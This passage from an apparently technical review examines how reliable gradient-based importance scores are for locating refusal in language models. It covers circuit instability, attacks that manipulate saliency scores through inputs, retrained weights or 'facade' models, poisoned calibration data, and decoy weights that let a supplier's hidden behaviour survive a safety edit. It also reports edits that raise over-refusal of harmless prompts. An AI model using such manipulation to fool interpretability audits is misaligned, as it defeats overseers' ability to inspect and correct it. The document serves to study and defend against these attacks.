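Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 Small, one prompt at a time. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of this effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For estimates from attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So some of the variation is in the effects themselves, and the approximation adds more.

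Averaging reduces both kinds of variation. With 128 prompts, the uncertainty in the average is about 4% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 9% if it equals the mean. These errors are small for a single score, but they matter when a cut-off has to separate many connections with nearly equal scores.

To see the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset from the original at random, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times for GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on three simple language tasks, and found a new circuit each time with gradient-based methods. They also tried new prompts from the same generator and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's:

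| What changed | Average overlap of two circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The order of the three rows is surprising, because in theory a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new sample of the same size. The rows may not be directly comparable, since paraphrasing, for instance, covered only two of the three tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under bootstrap resampling is above 0.8, and the average here is well below that.

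The settings mattered even more than the data. On one task, two variants of the method found circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with an overlap of 0.086. The circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three. Because they differed so much in size, their overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger had contained all of the smaller. They reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with errors of 0.20 and 0.19, so a low overlap doesn't always mean that one of the circuits is wrong.

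### Mixed prompts as a source of variation

Two replies appeared in June 2026. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of the instability to the scores and part to the prompts.

The scoring problem concerns integrated gradients computed as one prompt gradually changes into another. The usual version multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the way. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and then stays at 1 while the gradient is 0. The usual score is 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1, but the true effect is 2. Wu and colleagues multiply the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step and add the results, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.

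They compared the two versions on four models and three tasks, using four separate samples of 1,000 prompts to find circuits. The corrected scores gave circuits that were at least as stable as the old ones, and often more so, and that reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well. At least some of the instability therefore comes from avoidable errors in the scores.

Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. When the task was to match a verb to its subject, GPT-2 Small's circuits fell into two groups, with heavy overlap within each group and almost none between them. What a person would call the same task activated different parts of the model depending on the wording.

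A mixed dataset produces an average of several circuits, and the average shifts with the mix. If 100 prompts come equally from two templates, a bootstrap sample will typically contain about 55 from one and 45 from the other. The average score of a connection that only one template uses then changes by about 10%, which can be enough to move the connection across the cut-off.

More data would stabilise the mix, but it would not help with templates missing from the dataset. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be worded in a practically unlimited number of ways. They also tested models trained to use few weights, which should have less room for separate circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in those models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

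These experiments did not involve refusal, but the concern easily extends to it. A harmful request can come as a direct order, a story or a piece of code. If a chat model handles these forms differently, a calibration set of only direct orders could yield a stable mask that leaves out weights needed for refusing the other forms.

### Different circuits that do the same work

The other reply, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), questions whether structural differences matter. It uses a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, and must continue with D. The rule stays the same while the words range from rare to common. Testing five Pythia models on five mixtures of words, with three repetitions each, produced 75 circuits.

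Circuits from the same mixture had an average overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model (70 million weights) and 0.385 in the largest (1.4 billion). The overlap between circuits from different mixtures was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower, so most of the disagreement arose even when the kind of input stayed the same.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing connections do. They took the connections that all five mixtures had in common and added those selected with only one mixture. The average gain on the other mixtures was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the mixture used to select the additions, which suggests that the additions were not specialised. Adding the same number of random connections helped very little.

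In the same study, the connections present in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, and the share was lower in larger models. The connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. Keeping only the parts selected every time, as the ten-way overlap does, can therefore discard parts that are important and fairly stable. A majority vote over several calibration sets would be worth trying for weight masks.

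The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while those found with common words reached 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits found with rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. To check their tests, they also trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

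This is only limited reassurance about gradient scores, because all 75 circuits came from ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time and measures the effect by activation patching. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used integrated gradients to select the same number of connections, the resulting circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Ranking connections separately can select ones that don't join up. Differences between gradient-based selections may therefore be harmless in some cases and real failures in others. Disjoint sets can produce the same behaviour for refusal too.

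### Neurons selected by trained probes

A different kind of score can be much more stable. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe on each layer's neuron activity to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe gives every neuron a coefficient, and *NeST* keeps the neurons whose coefficients are positive and far above the layer's average.

Across ten language models, retraining the probes with different random seeds gave an average overlap of 76.8% between the selected parts, and replacing one collection of harmful prompts with another gave 90.2%. Individual models ranged from 63.3% to 90.5% across seeds and from 83.9% to 94.9% across collections. New data changed the selection less than a new seed did, but the harmless prompts stayed the same in the comparison of collections. The seed matters because a probe with thousands of inputs can often separate its examples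 in many equally good ways, and its random starting point affects which one it learns.

The 90.2% figure measures overlap between two sets, so it is not directly comparable with SNIP's 0.29, which measures overlap across ten. If ten equal-sized selections had an average pairwise overlap of 0.90, their ten-way overlap would be between about 0.5 and 0.8. That would still be well above the SNIP figures, but Behrouzi and colleagues did not test whether the agreement holds across ten collections.

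The scores also differ in that they use no gradients and rate whole neurons, which combine thousands of weights and so average out some of the noise. A high coefficient means that a neuron's activity helps to predict whether a prompt is harmful. The neuron may still have little influence on whether the model refuses, so a very stable selection can contain the wrong neurons.

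## Deliberate manipulation of importance scores

Masks change by accident when the calibration data change, but someone could also distort importance scores on purpose. Researchers have done this many times with scores for pixels and words. Input manipulation slightly alters a single image or text so that its scores change but the model's prediction does not. Model manipulation alters the network's weights so that the scores become misleading on almost any input while accuracy stays about the same.

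### Manipulating the input

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for the change to a photograph that would disturb its heatmap most while leaving the predicted label the same. They changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. They tested 512 photographs with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP. In one example, the classifier still labelled the image as a truck, but the heatmap now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

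Importance scores can change substantially even without an attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average. Deliberate changes disrupted the scores far more. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made heatmaps match a picture of their choice. They adjusted the image to minimise

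‖heatmap − target‖² + γ·‖change in output‖²

where γ sets how strongly the search must preserve the output. They ran this on 100 photographs for each of six methods, including integrated gradients and LRP. Every photograph kept its label, and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001. They gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and produced another heatmap that spelled out a message saying that someone had manipulated it.

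Newer models have the same weakness. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) demonstrates targeted manipulation on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attack needs only partial knowledge of the model and works across several architectures and explanation methods.

### Sharp bends in the output

A contour line on a map connects points of equal height, and the steepest way uphill is at right angles to it. If the contour turns a sharp corner, a hiker who follows it around stays at the same height, but the uphill direction changes sharply. Similarly, the gradient of a neural network can change direction sharply while the output stays the same.

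The function max(a, b), which a small ReLU network can compute exactly, has such a corner:

| a | b | Output | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

Changing each input by 0.01 completely reverses the explanation but leaves the output unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, in smooth networks, moving along a contour of constant output can change the gradient's direction by at most the contour's largest curvature times the distance travelled. ReLU networks have corners, where the curvature is infinite, so this result does not limit how much their gradients can change direction.

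Importance scores are easier to manipulate when the input is large. Suppose a unit computes w·x, with weights of equal magnitude whose squares add up to 1. If an attacker raises or lowers every input by 0.01 to move w·x as far as possible, it moves by 0.28 for a small image with 784 pixels and by 3.9 for a photograph with 150,528 colour values. This fits Ghorbani and colleagues' observation that small images were harder to manipulate.

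In a network with only one such unit, the change that disturbs the explanation most also disturbs the prediction most. In deeper networks, these can be two different changes. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between them for 1,000 small images and found that they were often nearly perpendicular.

They also pointed out that, strictly speaking, the heatmaps are correct. The gradient gives the network's sensitivity to tiny changes in each of the two images, and that sensitivity differs greatly between them. The mistake is to treat it as a stable fact about what the network relies on.

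### Manipulating the model

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three image classifiers with the loss

classification loss + λ · (distance between the heatmap and a chosen false heatmap)

In one version, the heatmap always had to highlight the border of the image. This manipulation of GradCAM succeeded, by Heo and colleagues' own threshold, on 82% to 97% of 10,000 new photographs, depending on the classifier. Accuracy on new photographs fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across all versions. GradCAM had passed the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so a method that passes them can still be manipulated.

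A more ambitious version of the manipulation was meant to swap the heatmaps for "elephant" and "fire truck" in images that contained both. With LRP, the swap worked about 95% of the time on VGG19, about a third of the time on ResNet50, and never on DenseNet121.

Heo and colleagues tested whether one retrained classifier had really started using the border, which would have made its new heatmaps accurate. They disturbed pixels in order of their scores. The original heatmap was still a good guide to which pixels mattered to the retrained network, but disturbing the pixels that the new heatmap ranked highest did less damage than disturbing random ones. The network still relied on much the same parts of the image as before, and the comparison with random pixels was enough to show that the new explanation was false.

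In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) added a small "facade" model to an unchanged language model. They trained the facade to have large gradients on irrelevant words while giving every answer nearly the same probability. Summing the two models' outputs keeps the original's predictions, but the gradients come mostly from the facade. This is possible because a function can have tiny values and a steep slope. For example, 0.001·sin(10,000x) stays within ±0.001, but its slope reaches 10.

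The table shows their results for a facade aimed at the first word of the text. The last two columns give how often the first word received the highest score:

| Task | Accuracy | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.7% → 92.8% | 8.3% → 99.5% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 90.7% → 90.5% | 0.6% → 98.3% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Answering questions about a text | 77.0% → 77.0% | 0.5% → 49.0% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
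| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 95.9% → 95.5% | 5.8% → 97.4% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

The biography classifier had learned to rely on gender. Its gradient scores for gendered words such as "he" and "her" were originally 15% above the average for all words. A facade aimed at common words such as "the" lowered the scores for gendered words to 56% below average, so an auditor who looked only at gradients would have missed the bias.

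Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path, so the facade's steep rises and falls largely cancel. This is a likelier reason for its resistance than the one Wang and colleagues give, implementation invariance, which means that two models with identical outputs on all inputs get identical scores. Plain gradients have this property too. The resistance is also limited, since integrated gradients ranked the first word highest 47.8% of the time when Wang and colleagues trained the original sentiment model to have small gradients before adding the facade.

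*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why model manipulation is so easy. Real data fill only a thin slice of all possible inputs. Accuracy on real data constrains the model within that slice, but not its slope at right angles to the slice. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, are equally bright in every real image. The functions x₁ and 101x₁ − 100x₂ then make the same predictions on all real images, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (101, −100).

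Attacks on SHAP and LIME, which don't use gradients, exploit the same freedom. SHAP and LIME test a model on artificial inputs, so a discriminatory model can appear fair by behaving differently on those inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated such an attack to test measures of explanation quality. One measure, AXE, always rated the correct explanation above the false ones, so auditors may be able to detect this manipulation even if they can't prevent it.

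*DiffGradCAM* (2025) trains image classifiers whose heatmaps highlight the edges of the picture, and traces part of the problem to methods that explain only one class's logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A model can therefore add the same steep function to every logit, distorting each logit's gradient without changing any prediction. The paper proposes explaining the whole decision instead of a single logit. SNIP and Fisher scores usually start from log-probabilities, where a shift common to all logits cancels, so this trick doesn't affect them.

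### Defences and how well they work

Smoothing the corners is the most direct defence. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with the softplus function, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, which bends more gently as β decreases. In the max(a, b) example, β = 1 gives gradients of about 0.5 for both inputs at both points, so the explanation barely changes. But the smoothed function outputs 1.69 instead of 1.00, so its gradients explain a somewhat different function from the one the user is interested in. Dombrowski and colleagues used the smoothed copy only to compute heatmaps. Lowering β recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images, and the smoothed method was also harder to attack directly.

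SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, has a similar effect but takes 10 to 50 times as much computation. It has had mixed results against model manipulation. To manipulate its scores convincingly, Heo and colleagues had to accept a loss of about 10 percentage points in top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true label is among the model's five best guesses). But on film reviews, Wang and colleagues' facade made SmoothGrad rank the first word highest 98.3% of the time, presumably because the noise was too small to average out the facade's gradients.

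Adversarial training, the standard defence for predictions, trains a model on inputs altered to cause mistakes. It does little to protect explanations. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, attacked the heatmaps of two classifiers of handwritten digits and measured how many of the top quarter of pixels, ranked by importance, stayed there. The figure was 57.3% for an ordinary network and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one, where chance would give 25%. When they trained a network specifically to keep its heatmaps stable, more than 80% stayed. Heo and colleagues also manipulated an adversarially trained model.

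Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, found a way to train for stable explanations that takes less computation. They move each training example at right angles to its gradient and train the network to keep its prediction the same, which stops the gradient from changing direction. Under their strongest untargeted attack on small pictures of clothing, 70% of the most important pixels still ranked among the most important, compared with 48% for softplus smoothing. The gap between the two defences was much smaller under the weakest attacks. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 88.4%, and was lower when they trained against larger changes.

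The only guarantees come from certified bounds. Levine and colleagues create many noisy copies of an image, let each copy vote for the highest-scoring pixels, and use the share of votes as the final score. An attacker who can move the image by a distance ρ can shift these shares only so far when the noise has standard deviation σ. A pixel with vote share p stays ahead of every pixel whose share is at most

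Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 2ρ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ρ is a tenth of σ, a pixel with 90% of the votes stays ahead of any pixel with less than 86%. In practice, the estimated shares need a margin for sampling error as well. With 50 copies, that margin is so wide that the guarantee is worthless, so Levine and colleagues used 8,192.

Their reported bounds cover very small attacks. For photographs, they set ρ to 0.03, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255, as Ghorbani and colleagues allowed, moves the image about 400 times as far. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) refines the guarantee by labelling each pixel important or unimportant and certifying each label separately.

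### Why adversarial training makes heatmaps sparse

Adversarially trained image models have long been known for clean heatmaps, in which a few pixels stand out and most are near zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for this that doesn't depend on trustworthiness, so a clean heatmap alone doesn't show that a model's explanations are more trustworthy.

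If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the output of a linear model can move by at most

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + ... )

where the g's are the gradients for the pixels. Training against such attacks therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients, and this kind of penalty tends to push small values all the way to zero. Suppose one pixel carries a signal of strength 1 and another carries the same signal at strength 0.5. Gradients of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both detect it equally well, but their absolute sums are 1 and 1.2, so the penalty favours using one pixel. Penalising the sum of squares would favour using both, because the sums are 1 and 0.8.

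Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the data and the network grow and the allowed attack shrinks, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one with the smallest combination of average absolute gradients and complexity. The theorem requires a penalty on large weights and covers a close variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain losses. Their experiments with much deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet showed the same pattern. As the theory would suggest, attacks that limited the sum of squared changes did not make the heatmaps sparser.

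A sparse heatmap may thus accurately describe a model that uses fewer pixels but still be easy to manipulate. It may also be less stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that adversarial training can make heatmaps less stable relative to changes in the model's output, and proposes smoothing the network's internal feature maps to fix this.

### The threat to weight scores

All these experiments tested attacks on explanations of predictions, not on the scores used to choose weights for safety edits, so the risk to safety edits is an inference.

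The nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues, which tested influence functions. These estimate which training images mattered most for a prediction by comparing the weight gradients of the test image with those of each training image. When Ghorbani and colleagues changed only the test image, by at most 8 per colour value, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. The new ranking must have come from changes in the test image's weight gradients, so small input changes can disturb weight gradients too. However, the experiment covered only the last layer of an image classifier and one image at a time, whereas a saliency mask averages over many examples.

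People who edit their own model also choose the calibration set, so an attacker can manipulate its inputs only if the data come from elsewhere. Many researchers borrow public collections of harmful requests. A poisoned example in such a collection would only have to look like an ordinary harmful request, whereas a manipulated photograph has to look identical to a genuine one.

How much one poisoned example can change a weight's average importance depends on the score used. Suppose a weight gets the same score on each of 128 examples, and someone replaces one of them. Doubling the weight's average SNIP score would require a gradient 129 times the usual size on the poisoned example. Doubling its average Fisher score would require a gradient only about 11 times the usual size, because the Fisher score squares the gradient. A single example can't lower either average by more than 1/128, but it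 can raise other weights' scores above the cut-off and so push an important weight out of the mask.

Levine and colleagues' voting idea would help limit this kind of manipulation. If each example counts as one vote for each weight in its top 1%, a poisoned example can change a weight's total by only one vote, no matter how large its gradients are.

Model manipulation becomes a concern when the model comes from an untrusted supplier. Such a supplier could do harm more directly, for instance by training in a hidden behaviour, so distorting the scores makes sense mainly if they expect the recipient to edit the model and want a behaviour to survive the edit. They could distort Fisher rankings without retraining the model, since rescaling consecutive layers reorders the rankings without changing any output.

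A facade could plausibly affect weight scores as well. In each layer, the gradients for inputs and weights are both computed from the same error signal, so a component that inflates one will often inflate the other. Its weights could then fill a mask as decoys. Averaging over the calibration set would not remove them the way SmoothGrad's averaging can, because the scores are absolute values or squares, which never cancel out. Ranking weights within each row, as Wei and colleagues do, would limit how many decoys could enter the mask.

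Wang and colleagues advise auditors to use several methods that differ as much as possible. For weights, Wanda is a good second method because misleading gradients can't affect it. Zeroing can also be tested directly, since comparing the result with that of zeroing a random set of weights exposes both decoys and accidental errors. Freezing is harder to check, because a model with frozen decoys behaves normally until later training changes the weights that matter. Anyone who plans to freeze weights in a model from an untrusted supplier should first zero those weights in a spare copy, then fine-tune another copy with them frozen to see whether its refusals survive.

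## Whether high-scoring parts control the behaviour

The most direct check on an importance score is to remove parts of the model and measure the damage. In a deletion test, researchers remove the lowest-scoring parts from one copy of the model and the same number of the highest-scoring parts from another. If the scores are faithful, the first copy should still work and the second should not. If the scores are no better than random, both copies should get worse by about the same amount.

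Testing a ranking by removing only the highest-scoring parts, or only the lowest-scoring ones, can mislead. The top of any ranking looks important if the model is so fragile that it breaks whichever parts are removed, and the bottom of any ranking looks dispensable if the model is robust enough to survive almost any small removal.

### Damage from the removal itself

Deletion can also push a model into states that did not occur in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new classifiers on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, and the original classifier failed mainly because it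 had not been trained on pictures like these.

One remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It scores every pixel in the training and test images, replaces the highest-scoring fraction with the average colour, and trains new classifiers from scratch on the result. The better the scores identify important pixels, the more accuracy should fall.

Hooker and colleagues compared results with and without retraining on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy soon fell anyway when they didn't retrain the model, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

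On three photo datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random removal. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two of its variants far outperformed random removal. One squares the gradients from noisy copies of each image before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

ROAR also has problems. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The result also depends on the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed this with photographs of birds. Removing half of each picture as scattered random pixels left 71% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same size left 28%, although neither choice used any information about the classifier. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the model, but it makes the heatmap select more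 compact patches, and this improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, so compactness may account for part of their success.

When the deleted parts are weights, a random-mask control is a better safeguard than retraining. If someone deletes the weights behind a model's refusals and then repeats the safety training, other weights can learn to refuse, so the test measures how easily the model relearns. People also often deploy edited chat models without retraining them, so any damage from unfamiliar internal states is a real effect of the edit.

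### Seven rankings on five language models

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, July 2026) reports deletion tests on five language models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The tests zeroed whole rows of weight matrices; each row produces one number in a layer's output. The paper compares seven rankings of the rows. One was random, and three used the size of the weights, the size of the activations, or both (a version of Wanda). One used integrated gradients, one used LRP, and the last averaged the ranks from those two. The scores that needed data were computed on 128 short passages of Wikipedia text.

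They measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. LLaMA-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6 before any deletion. These are its results after zeroing 30% of the rows, along with the rank correlation between scores from 8 passages and scores from all 128:

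| Ranking | Stability | Lowest 30% zeroed | Highest 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Activation size | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Average of the two | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

Integrated gradients and LRP identified dispensable rows far better than the size-based rankings did. On all five models, zeroing the 30% of rows they ranked lowest kept perplexity below 1,000, while every size-based ranking raised it above 48,000. But even a perplexity of 98 means the model is badly damaged. Smaller deletions are more realistic. Zeroing the lowest 10% gave a perplexity of 18 with integrated gradients and about 20,000 with Wanda.

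The last column is less informative because all its numbers describe models that no longer work. A model that gave every possible next token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Results for smaller deletions are easier to interpret. LLaMA-3.2-1B starts with a perplexity of 16.5. Zeroing the 5% of rows that LRP scored lowest raised it to 21, and zeroing the 5% it scored highest raised it to 387,000, compared with about 1,000 to 15,000 for random rows. LRP therefore did well at both ends of its ranking. Activation size did well only at the top, since zeroing its highest rows gave 298,000 but zeroing its lowest gave 430.

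Eswar and colleagues subtract one perplexity from the other to get a single "validity gap", but the larger number largely determines the result. On Qwen3-8B, ranking rows by weight size gives a gap of 1.65 billion, and integrated gradients gives 27 million. Yet zeroing the lowest-ranked rows gives a perplexity of 7.4 million for weight size and 229 for integrated gradients. The subtraction is also supposed to cancel the damage that any removal would cause. That would work only if this damage added the same amount to both perplexities, which is unlikely because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss. The comparison with random rows is a better answer to the objection about unfamiliar states.

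### A stable ranking can be wrong

Wanda's ranking hardly changed when the number of passages rose from 8 to 128, and its masks had an overlap of 0.98. Yet the rows it ranked least important were essential. Much of the ranking's stability comes from the sizes of the weights, which don't depend on the passages, so the stability is not evidence that the ranking is faithful.

Integrated gradients showed the opposite pattern. Its masks from 8 and 128 passages had an overlap of 0.76, but zeroing the rows in each mask gave similar perplexities, 123 and 98. The rows that differed between the masks apparently mattered little. This makes the unstable SNIP masks that Li and colleagues found somewhat less worrying, but whether the same is true of refusal needs a separate test.

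The result doesn't discredit every use of Wanda. Eswar and colleagues summed its scores within each row and ranked the rows across the whole model, whereas Wei and colleagues used it to rank individual weights within a row. Size-based scores tend to be higher in late layers, so pruning by a whole-model ranking removes too much from the early ones.

How much of the success of the other two methods comes from choosing the right layers? Eswar and colleagues also ran layer-matched controls for both methods:

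| Rows zeroed (30%) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest by integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| Random, with the same number per layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Lowest by LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random, with the same number per layer | 459 | 649 |
| Random across the whole model | 762,286 | 7.19 million |

The rows LRP selected did slightly worse than random rows from the same layers, so its advantage in this test came from its choice of layers, as SNIP's did in untrained networks. Integrated gradients benefited from selecting particular rows, although most of its improvement over fully random deletion also came from its choice of layers. Eswar and colleagues conclude that the choice of layers doesn't explain the averaged ranking's success, because that ranking beats both of these controls. However, the choice of layers does explain LRP's success when it is used alone.

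### Making a model refuse by zeroing rows

Finding rows that a model can do without is easier than finding rows that matter for one behaviour. Eswar and colleagues tried the harder task by searching chat models for rows that make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Zeroing those rows should make the model refuse such requests.

They used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests for each topic. For every request, they measured how strongly each row favoured openings such as "Sure" over openings such as "Unfortunately". They ranked the rows within each layer and subtracted the ranks for harmless requests from the ranks for harmful ones. They also subtracted a penalty for rows the model needs for ordinary text, then zeroed the rows with the highest resulting scores.

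For LRP on LLaMA-3.1-8B, they compared the edit with three layer-matched random masks per topic. The last two columns give the share of 500 harmful test prompts that the model refused:

| Topic | Rows zeroed | LRP's rows | Layer-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 |
| Adult content | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 |

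Here the choice of rows within each layer clearly mattered. This is good evidence that gradient-based scores can find parts that influence refusal.

The gaps overstate the effect of the edit. The unedited model already refused 0.488 of the hate prompts, so zeroing LRP's rows raised refusal by about 0.33 and zeroing random rows lowered it by about 0.21. The medical control is even harder to interpret. Zeroing a random 2% of rows raised perplexity to 32, compared with 13 for the hate edit, which zeroed the same number. With a random 10% zeroed, the model could probably no longer write a recognizable refusal, so the 0.003 may reflect general damage more than a specific effect on refusal.

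Eswar and colleagues also chose the settings for each edit from 36 combinations, picking the one that produced the most refusals on the test prompts while keeping side effects within set limits. This favours the edit, but not by enough to explain the difference. The six combinations they list for hate gave refusal rates between 0.61 and 0.81.

Both the scores and the automatic judge may also be responding to the typical wording of refusals. Eswar and colleagues address this concern with results on SorryBench, a separate collection of harmful questions. With the hate edits, refusal rates on the relevant questions were 94% using LRP and 80% using integrated gradients. With the crime edits, they were 86% and 76%. But zeroing a small random set of rows gave 78% for hate and 84% for crime, so most of the transfer to SorryBench didn't depend on the scores.

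Ranking rows by activation size lowered the refusal rate on every topic, including a drop from 0.488 to 0.124 on hate prompts.

### What the edits cost

The edited models rarely refused the harmless half of the paired requests. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a harder test made up of harmless prompts that sound alarming, their over-refusal rate rose from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88.

The hate and crime edits also lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points, from 51% before editing. With LRP, the medical and legal edits destroyed the model's general ability. It solved none of the mathematics problems, and its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell from 0.68 to 0.23, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four answers.

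Integrated gradients avoided that collapse by zeroing only 1% of the rows for these two topics. Its refusal rate was lower than LRP's on medical prompts (0.576, against 0.742 in LRP's main run) and higher on legal ones (0.540 against 0.480), but mathematics scores still fell by 33 to 45 points.

Eswar and colleagues call a selection specific if it beats the layer-matched control. The edits look much less specific by the measure of Barez and colleagues, which compares the effect on the target with the effects on other behaviours. The LRP edit for hate raised refusal of hate prompts by about 0.33 and over-refusal by 0.48, and lowered mathematics accuracy by 0.22. Counting only those two side effects, its specificity is 0.33/(0.33 + 0.48 + 0.22), or about 0.32.

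### Different rows with the same effect

LRP and integrated gradients both made models refuse, but they selected largely different rows. The overlap between their top 1% was 0.03 to 0.06 for every model and topic, compared with 0.005 expected by chance, so each method's selection contained roughly 6% to 11% of the other's rows. Switching methods changed the selection far more than switching between some topics did. On Qwen3-8B, LRP's selections for hate and crime overlapped by 0.445, while the two methods' selections for hate overlapped by 0.049.

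Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different small sets of rows will do for the edit. Deleting one such set is enough to change the behaviour, whereas deleting one of two harm detectors that back each other up would change nothing. A chain, which breaks when any link is cut, may be a better comparison. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, integrated gradients favoured early layers and LRP favoured later ones, so the two edits may interrupt the same process at different stages, though the results don't establish this.

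No method was best in every comparison. On the two smallest models, integrated gradients produced more refusals than LRP in nine of ten comparisons, and on the two larger ones each method did better in about half. For crime prompts, integrated gradients led by 0.980 to 0.810 on LLaMA-3.2-3B, but LRP led by 0.974 to 0.906 on Qwen3-8B. A method that worked on one model therefore needs testing again on the next.

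Eswar and colleagues' results support the general idea of using gradients to find important parts. However, they did not test SNIP or Fisher scores, and the methods they did test differ from those behind most safety edits. One of them, integrated gradients, is less affected by saturation. They also scored whole rows, each containing thousands of weights, so errors in the individual weights' scores may partly cancel.

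### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Many researchers assume that finding where a model stores something shows them where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a six-billion-weight language model.

Each fact was located by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in, the researcher adds random noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then patches in the original activations of a few neighbouring layers. If this restores the right answer, those layers carry information about the fact.

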